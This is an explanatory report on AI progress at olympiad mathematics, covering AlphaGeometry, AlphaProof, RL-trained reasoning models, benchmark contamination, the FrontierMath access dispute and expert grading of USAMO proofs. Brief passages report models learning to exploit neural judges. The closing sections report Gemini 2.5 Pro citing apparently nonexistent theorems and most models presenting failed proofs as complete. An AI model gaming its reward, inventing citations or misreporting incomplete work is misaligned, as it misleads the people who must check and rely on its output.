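Christiano calculated in advance how much the bet's outcome should change an observer's trust in the two forecasters. If the observer had trusted them equally, a gold should lead the observer to trust Yudkowsky, who gave it 16 percent, twice as much as Christiano, who gave it 8. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If there was no gold, Christiano would gain by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He later moved the advice about reweighting to a footnote, because neither man had studied the question carefully and it would be reasonable to hardly update at all. Yudkowsky won, but his forecast still meant odds of more than five to one against gold.

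The tournament offers more evidence, though less than it appears to. Multiplying the four ratios in the table would favor the domain experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the questions were independent. All four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so someone who misjudged that trend would probably have missed them all. Over the 38 questions the institute has scored, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

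Christiano also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world, from 25 to 40 percent. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that he considered a gold twice as likely if such AI arrives by then as if it does not. Some people thought a gold would show less. In the discussion of the $500 wager, a former member of South Korea's IMO team pointed out that Olympiad problems have solutions about a page long and that contestants know a solution exists, while researchers can't count on either.

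A medal is also a noisy measure of mathematical ability. Christiano had raised his estimate for gold above his estimate for the hardest problem partly because AI would get four chances, and one of the four papers might suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought the 2015 paper suited them in this way, because a specialized program might solve five of its problems even if it had no hope of solving the sixth. In 2025, both gold-level systems scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold, so either would have dropped to silver if it had lost one point, even though its ability would have been almost the same.

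## July 2024: a silver-medal score from formal systems

DeepMind's programs earned 28 points at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. DeepMind needed a separate geometry program because, according to Hubert and colleagues, Mathlib lacked basic tools for Olympiad geometry at the time, including incircles and congruence. This made it impractical even to state many of the geometry problems in Lean.

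### AlphaGeometry: deduction plus new points

Contest geometry proofs often require adding a point that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The proof is routine once D is added, but thinking of D takes some insight, and in harder problems there are infinitely many points to choose from.

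In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave these two jobs to different programs. A symbolic engine handles the deduction. It applies a list of geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" to the known facts until nothing new appears. Many geometry proofs also add and subtract angles or compare ratios, so the engine turns every such equality into a linear equation, taking logarithms for the ratios. Suppose the known facts include a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The first gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d. The engine can easily list such consequences using Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. It alternates between the rules and the algebra, using the results of each in the other, and usually finishes within seconds.

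If the engine still hasn't deduced the goal, a language model takes the problem as input and outputs one new construction, such as the point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine then runs again on the larger diagram. The search keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions at a time and continues for up to 16 rounds. The model has 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was tiny for a language model even then.

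Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can learn from, so the team generated its own:

1. A program draws a random diagram by combining simple constructions.
2. The engine deduces every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces the deductions backwards to find the steps and starting assumptions that the proof needs.
4. It then looks for points that appear in the proof but not in the statement of the fact. These become the auxiliary points that the language model learns to propose.

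In one diagram, for example, the program deduces that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two other points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw those lines. Someone who saw only the statement would struggle to find D and E, but the program already has them because it started from the whole diagram.

The team ran this process on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, it had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary points. None of the test problems was among the 100 million. The team trained the model first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. Without the first stage, AlphaGeometry solved four fewer test problems, which suggests that proposing useful points depends on learning what the engine can deduce by itself.

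The test set had 30 problems, covering the three-quarters of recent IMO geometry that AlphaGeometry's specialized language could express. AlphaGeometry solved 25. Trinh and colleagues put the average gold medallist at 25.9, counting contestants' partial marks as fractions of a problem, so that 4 points out of 7 is 0.57. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 problem never used the condition that a certain point was a midpoint, so it proved a more general theorem than the translated problem it had received. The contest's original problem also required one point to lie between two others, which the general version doesn't guarantee.

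### How much the neural network contributed

The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 18 with hand-written heuristics for adding points and 25 with the language model. Based on these figures, the learned ability to choose where to add points seems to be the most valuable part of the system.

Later work makes that less clear. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, translates a diagram into polynomial equations and solves them. Trinh and colleagues had credited it with 10 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and found that it could solve 15. It solved 21 when combined with symbolic deduction, without any neural network, and 27 when combined with AlphaGeometry.

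Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed the more direct challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They built a deduction engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and it solved 25 problems when given random extra points. When they favored points with some visible significance, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle, it solved 28. This system, HAGeo, runs on ordinary processors.

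| Method | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, as first reported | 10 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Wu's method with rules and algebra | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (one proof wrong) |
| Random points, faster engine | 25 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

On a larger set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43 percent, random points 50 percent and HAGeo 64 percent. The comparison didn't fully isolate the network's effect, because the random method had a better engine and Duan and colleagues cut AlphaGeometry's search from 512 sequences at a time to 16 to fit it into the same hour and a half on one machine. Evidently, a fast engine and thousands of guesses can replace a neural network on many Olympiad problems. The comparison doesn't show whether a network would still help much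 with an engine that fast.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs. Its solution to problem 1 from 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so the correct score is 24. AlphaGeometry had no counterpart to Lean's kernel, so a flaw in its engine could produce an invalid proof that no other check would catch.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The first AlphaGeometry could not have attempted the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, because its language could not express that two angles add up to 180 degrees. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes additions to the language for linear equations of angles and distances, problems about moving points, and questions that ask for a value. With these additions, the language could express 88 percent of IMO geometry problems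 from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 percent.

The new engine was also more than 300 times faster, cutting the average running time on a set of 25 hard problems from almost 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. It could also handle two names for the same point, which permits a common trick. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. If that is hard to prove directly, the language model can instead propose X′, a point where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ is also on line b, then X′ and X are both the intersection of a and b, so they are the same point, and X is on the circle.

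The team trained new language models, built on Google's Gemini, on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of these used auxiliary points, compared with 9 percent before. Along with the problem, the program now gave the models the facts that the engine had deduced, the further facts it could deduce if the goal were true, and those that looked true when measured on the diagram. Several searches ran in parallel and shared any facts they proved about the original problem.

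AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems (84 percent), compared with 27 (54 percent) for its predecessor. The 50 are translations of all 45 geometry problems from 25 years of the IMO, some of them split in two. An average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. The system's formal language still couldn't express six of the eight problems it missed, such as those involving inequalities, and it tried and failed to solve the other two. The engine alone solved 16. With 32 samples from the language model but no tree search, the system solved only 9 of the 26 problems that required new points, so much of the gain came from searching.

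### AlphaProof: scoring a proof that branches

AlphaProof treats proving in Lean as a game. Its network has 3 billion parameters and two outputs, a policy that proposes six tactics at a time and a value that estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. The design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

Every tactic costs one point, a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, one might expect the score to include the cost of every branch. AlphaProof counts only the longest:

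score(goal) = −1 + the lowest of its subgoals' scores.

Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two, one needing 3 more tactics and the other 7. AlphaProof counts only the longer branch, so the score is −1 − 7 = −8. Adding up the branches would give −1 − 3 − 7 = −11. If each branch needed 5 tactics instead, adding them up would still give −11, but AlphaProof's score would be −6. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages the program to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

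The search tree has an OR node wherever the program must choose between tactics, and an AND node wherever a tactic has created several subgoals. To choose a tactic, the search converts the estimated number of remaining steps, n, into a value

Q = 0.99^(n − 1).

A goal that needs one more tactic has a value of 1, one that needs 8 has a value of about 0.93, and one that needs 50 about 0.61. The search adds a bonus for tactics that it has rarely tried but to which the policy assigns a high probability. At an AND node, it reverses its preference and works on the subgoal that looks hardest, because time spent on the others is wasted if one subgoal turns out to be impossible. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search had also scored subgoals together, but by multiplying their estimated chances of success.

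AlphaProof samples additional tactics at goals that its search keeps returning to, and it merges tactics that lead to the same position. Unlike a chess program, which must commit to each move, it keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position.

### Eighty million problems

To give AlphaProof enough statements to train on, the team collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro translate each one into Lean many times. This produced about 80 million formal statements.

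Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. Gemini learned from these and then attempted problems that already had an expert translation. A quick run of AlphaProof checked each attempt by trying to prove it equivalent to the expert's statement, and the successful translations became new training examples. The final translator correctly translated 60 percent of a sample of 50 IMO problems on the first try. Its accuracy was 81 percent in algebra but only 33 percent in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements. A wrong translation can still help train the prover, but the prover may not learn much from it about the kind of problem it came from.

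Then the main training began. A program called the matchmaker repeatedly picked a statement and decided at random, with equal chances, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. It favored statements that were new or that AlphaProof had solved on only some recent attempts, and gave low priority to those AlphaProof always or never solved. A first attempt got a small search budget, and each failure raised the budget for the next attempt by 17 percent, up to a limit. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some human examples from Mathlib.

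This training took about 80,000 TPU-days. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day, so the total equals 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days. The training greatly reduced the search needed later. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search, a rate that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more steps.

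### Training on a single problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can use test-time RL. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous questions. Another program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. The most promising variants are used to generate more, in up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof then trains as usual on the variants and the original problem, and stops when it proves the original. Mathematicians often do something similar when stuck, and Hubert and colleagues cite George Pólya, who recommends it in *How to Solve It*.

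Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems: a corrected version of miniF2F, 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and the Putnam problems held out from training. The compute figures are averages per problem and exclude the main training.

| Method and compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
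| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first row already shows that miniF2F had become too easy to measure much. On the other two sets, extra computation brought steady gains, but the increases needed were enormous. The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solves about twice as many Putnam problems. This is useful for the compression argument because it measures how much additional machine thinking helps a fixed system on hard problems. Better training can reduce the computation needed, as the decline in search computation during the main training shows.

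With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76 percent of past IMO problems in number theory and 73 percent in algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics.

One of its shorter proofs gives an idea of its style. Problem 2 from 2020 takes four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1.

AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues include in their supplement, has two main steps. The first uses the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, a standard contest tool, to show that the product of the powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second uses `nlinarith`, a tactic that proves inequalities by combining known ones, with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. A human contestant might well find the first step, but would want an argument for the second rather than the set of hints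 AlphaProof found to make the calculation work.

### The 2024 contest

DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the IMO released its problems. The version of AlphaProof that took part had been trained in a similar way to the one in the table above. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. These were the results:

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time | Points |
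|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| P5 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The total of 28 was the top of the silver range. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold threshold of 29, and only five solved P6. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, marked the proofs under the IMO's rules.

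For P4, AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point E on the line through B and the center of the triangle's inscribed circle, so that angle AEB is a right angle. This creates the pairs of similar triangles the proof needs. The 19-second solving time is counted from when the system received the translated problem.

Four of the problems, including the three AlphaProof solved, asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. P1, for instance, asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for all positive integers n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A Lean proof needs a definite statement, so the answer has to come first. DeepMind used the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, equipped with Python, to generate 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate.

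This worked well for P1 and P2, where it eliminated 99 and 98 percent of the wrong answers. The correct answer to P1 is the even integers. The plausible guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. For P6, AlphaProof eliminated only 7 percent of the wrong answers before the full proof attempts began. That problem asks for the smallest number c such that, for any function f of a certain kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. Disproving "the smallest c is 3" requires proving that 2 is always enough, which is a large part of the original problem.

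In the online discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, a reader noticed that the formal version of P6 in the published proofs already contained the answer, 2, and wondered whether people had supplied it. The mathematician Heather Macbeth asked much the same question when Wieser (2024) announced the result to Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Kevin Buzzard replied that the system had found the answers itself, and that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Gemini also found the right answer to P5, but AlphaProof couldn't prove it.

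### Was it worth a silver medal?

Buzzard first asked, with a smile, whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. Students have nine hours for all six. Scientific American reported that Gowers made the same objection more formally, writing that contestants given that much time for each problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher". Under the official time limit, only the geometry proof would have counted, for a score of 7 points.

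This objection seems to rule out any claim that the system matched a silver medallist under contest conditions, but it matters less for judging what the system could do at all. The time a parallel program takes depends partly on how many chips it has, and no earlier prover could have solved these problems even in three days. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the computation far exceeded what contestants are allowed, and they describe the result as equivalent to a silver medallist's *score*.

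The human translation is harder to assess. The judges DeepMind consulted beforehand were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. Contestants also receive the problems in their own language. But translating a problem into Lean takes more work than translating it into another human language. The experts' first attempts to translate P5 failed for a whole day, longer than the contest session itself. However, in a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three problems that AlphaProof solved. Human help with those translations therefore probably made little difference to the score, although someone still had to confirm that the automatic versions were right.

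Partial credit put the formal system at a disadvantage. A student who can't finish a problem may still earn a point or two for a useful idea, but a formal prover that fails has no proof to submit. AlphaProof therefore got no points for P3 and P5, when one more point would have been enough for gold.

The proofs' odd style also raises the question of what kind of ability they demonstrate. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who uses Lean, called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The proof of P2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, but does all the real work in the base case, so the inductive step is trivial. A scoring rule like the one above would do little to prevent this, because the pointless induction adds only one tactic, and the trivial branch is shorter than the real one and so doesn't affect the score. In the same discussion, Kim Morrison took the style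 as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mainly by playing against Lean, not by reading human proofs.

The solution to P6 was the most impressive result and the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls it "very brute-force" and describes lack of creativity as a common weakness of AI systems. Yet Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, written after the 2025 contest, says P6 was significantly harder than any problem AI systems solved that year. Gowers was impressed that a program could find such "a non-obvious construction". Students find P6 hard because few of them think of the right idea in time. A program that can test a huge number of ideas may reach the same proof without comparable insight, so the human success rate is a poor guide to how hard the problem was for AlphaProof.

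The failures in combinatorics have at least two plausible explanations. According to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the medium and hard problems that AlphaProof missed needed deeper understanding and more creativity. But the automatic translator also did worst in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer well-translated problems to practise on. Bad translations in the test can't explain its 20 percent on past combinatorics problems, because experts wrote those statements. Two failures at one contest are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

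### What the developers thought was missing

Hubert and colleagues list several limits of their work. Few academic groups could afford this much specialized training, and the system needs more efficient methods because it can run for days on a single problem. A deeper limit is that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research keeps adding new ones. They describe the step from contests to research as a move from problem solving to theory building, and they leave open how an AI system might acquire a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

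The Lean users who responded to Wieser disagreed about how far AI was from doing research mathematics. Buzzard thought it was very far. He argued that IMO problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques, and that the interesting conjectures in his own area of number theory couldn't yet be stated in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis could be, and he joked that proving it could be the next competition, adding that "everyone knows this is ridiculous".

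Morrison expected a more modest use to come much sooner. A mathematician working towards a large theorem often guesses that a smaller statement is true and would help, and may then spend days checking whether it is true. A program that could sometimes confirm such statements would save that time, even if nobody could follow its proofs. Luigi Massacci pointed out that few mathematicians have Google's computers, and that without them the answer might come too late to be useful.

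Joseph Myers suggested trying such systems on a thousand unsolved problems with simple statements. He didn't expect much progress on most of them, but thought a few might have easy solutions that people had missed.

At the end of its July 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind mentioned an experimental system built on Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language, so problems didn't have to be translated into a formal language. DeepMind had also tested this system on that year's IMO problems, but gave no score, saying only that the results "showed great promise".

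## September 2024 to spring 2025: models that found answers but could not write proofs

In September 2024, two months after the silver-medal result, OpenAI released o1, a general language model that reasons at length in ordinary prose before it answers. Within months, such models were scoring close to full marks on contests that require only a numerical answer. But when experts graded their written proofs in March 2025, most earned less than 5 percent of the points.

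A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Earlier language models could produce one when asked, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1's more effective. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI published few details of the method and hid the raw chains of thought from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained a similar model.

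### Training on answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. The team trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the team trained a second model, R1, with examples and extra rewards that made its reasoning easier to follow.

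For each mathematics problem, R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning and then gave a final answer in a fixed format. A simple program compared the answer with the correct one. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another for following the format, and the quality of its reasoning affected neither. The team did not use a neural network as a judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

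The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

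A rare success therefore counts for more. If only one of the eight attempts is right, that attempt's advantage is about +2.65. If seven are right, each correct attempt gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. When all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computation.

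The full update also limits how far the model can move at once. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

The clip function replaces any ρᵢ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once a successful attempt has become sufficiently more likely, making it even more likely brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

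DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

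### The rise on AIME

These are scores on the 2024 AIME. In a majority vote, the model attempts each question many times and submits its most common answer. OpenAI used 64 attempts and DeepSeek used 16.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1-preview | 45% | 57% |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |
| R1-Zero before reinforcement learning | 16% | – |
| R1-Zero after reinforcement learning | 78% | 87% |

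The figures for OpenAI's models come from the appendix to its announcement. The main text gives GPT-4o's score as 12 percent, or 1.8 questions out of 15. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts at each question, o1 averaged 13.9 out of 15, which was above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the proof contest for which AIME is a qualifier. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that by spring 2025, models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini had nearly saturated the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to distinguish between them.

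Majority voting works on AIME because a program can count identical integer answers. A program can't count proofs this way, since two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common.

### Contamination

The 2024 AIME had been public for months when OpenAI reported o1's score. If a model's training data include a test problem and its solution, the model may recall the answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Contest problems are especially prone to it because people post and discuss solutions online as soon as a contest ends.

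Recall alone probably doesn't explain R1-Zero's gains, since the network scored only 15.6 percent after pretraining, before reinforcement learning began. But the problems used in reinforcement learning could overlap with a test, and even a problem that isn't identical to a test problem can show the method for solving it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a whole solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do all the time. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls.

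Test designers can protect against contamination by keeping problems secret or by using a contest so new that no model could have trained on it. A new contest is a clean test only for models that already exist when its problems come out. Secret problems can be reused for years, but everyone has to trust the people who hold them.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of secret problems. More than 70 mathematicians helped make it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students.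 Tier 4, added later, consists of research-level problems.

On FrontierMath, a model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. The problem writers tried to choose answers that were hard to guess, but a model can still earn the point without a valid argument, as on AIME. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that the format restricts the benchmark to problems whose answer is an integer or another concrete expression, so its scores may not predict performance on problems that require a proof.

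On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its next reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2 percent. The previous best was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

**The dispute over access.** A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold.

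Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post, apologizing for the lack of openness and saying OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was genuine but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the withheld set, which was still in development.

One of the problem writers doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept a promise not to train on the problems. Other commenters thought a ban on training would leave the company its main advantage, which was that it could run the test whenever it liked and use the scores to choose between model designs.

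*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model on Epoch AI's list had reached 25 percent by September 2025. GPT-5 led with 24.83 percent, and o3 was fifth. These results don't show that OpenAI's original figure was false, because Glazer said OpenAI had let o3 reason for far longer than ordinary users could.

The most direct check came with a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports its scores separately for problems that Epoch AI had held out from OpenAI:

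| Problems | OpenAI had access | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences are in opposite directions and neither is statistically significant, so OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have inflated this model's scores much. But the held-out set had only 53 problems in the lower tiers and 20 in Tier 4, too few to rule out a modest advantage.

Keeping problems secret can't remove every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

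In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. The corrected version, released on June 12, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark. Earlier scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a model could have solved a problem correctly and received no credit.

The errors may also explain part of an apparent limit on models' abilities. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of several models from the GPT-5 period. Together, the runs solved 57 percent of the problems, and Epoch AI guessed that more runs would not raise the total to 70 percent. If the answer key was wrong on a substantial share of the problems, even a perfect solver would have reached a similar limit.

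Epoch AI had suggested that some Tier 4 problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", as quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google system for assisting mathematicians. That system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems in a blind test by Epoch AI, with no limit on its computation. The other scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and its report on GPT-5.4, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

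| System | Benchmark version | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

Some of the jump between the two halves of the table comes from the corrections. But Anthropic's models also improved quickly. As recently as early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on Tier 4. The Chinese news outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September 12, 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

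Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. It has no answer key and gives credit only for a proof or disproof in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four models scored zero.

### Experts grade the proofs

In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues used the 2025 USAMO to test whether models that did well on AIME could write proofs. Like the IMO, the USAMO has six proof problems worth 7 points each. The evaluation began within hours of the problems' release, which left almost no time for them to enter training data.

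Each model attempted every problem four times. The instructions asked for a complete proof and warned that skipping important steps would lower the grade. Each of the four graders had been on their country's IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for it. They practised on three problems from the previous year and wrote a marking scheme with partial credit. Two graders then marked each solution independently, without seeing the model's chain of thought.

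All six models in the first round scored below 5 percent. The team later added five more, whose solutions were not fully anonymous to the graders. The table shows average points, with separate columns for the two easiest problems.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version (added later) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (added later) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 25% |
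| o3 (added later) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini (added later) | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Grok 3 (added later) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.1% |

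The seven weakest models produced 168 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. The most expensive model, o1-pro, cost $228 to run and averaged 1.2 points. Of the four models that scored higher, Petrov and colleagues list only Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public. The other three came out later, so contamination is more likely to have affected their scores.

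The graders recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution, most often flawed logic. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a claim for one index and then treated it as proved for all. Models also dismissed essential steps as trivial, which o3-mini did especially often, and repeated the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Problem 3 asks whether Alice or Bob can always win a game. Most models argued for Bob, but the answer is Alice. The models' algebra and arithmetic were generally good.

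More troublingly, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it often cited theorems that don't seem to exist. All four of its attempts at problem 6 cited works that the team couldn't find.

Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models presented their solutions as complete in all but two attempts, both by o3 at problem 2. This matters for the compression argument because if a model can't identify its own failed proofs, someone has to check every one. When most of the proofs are wrong, checking them could easily take more time than the model saves.

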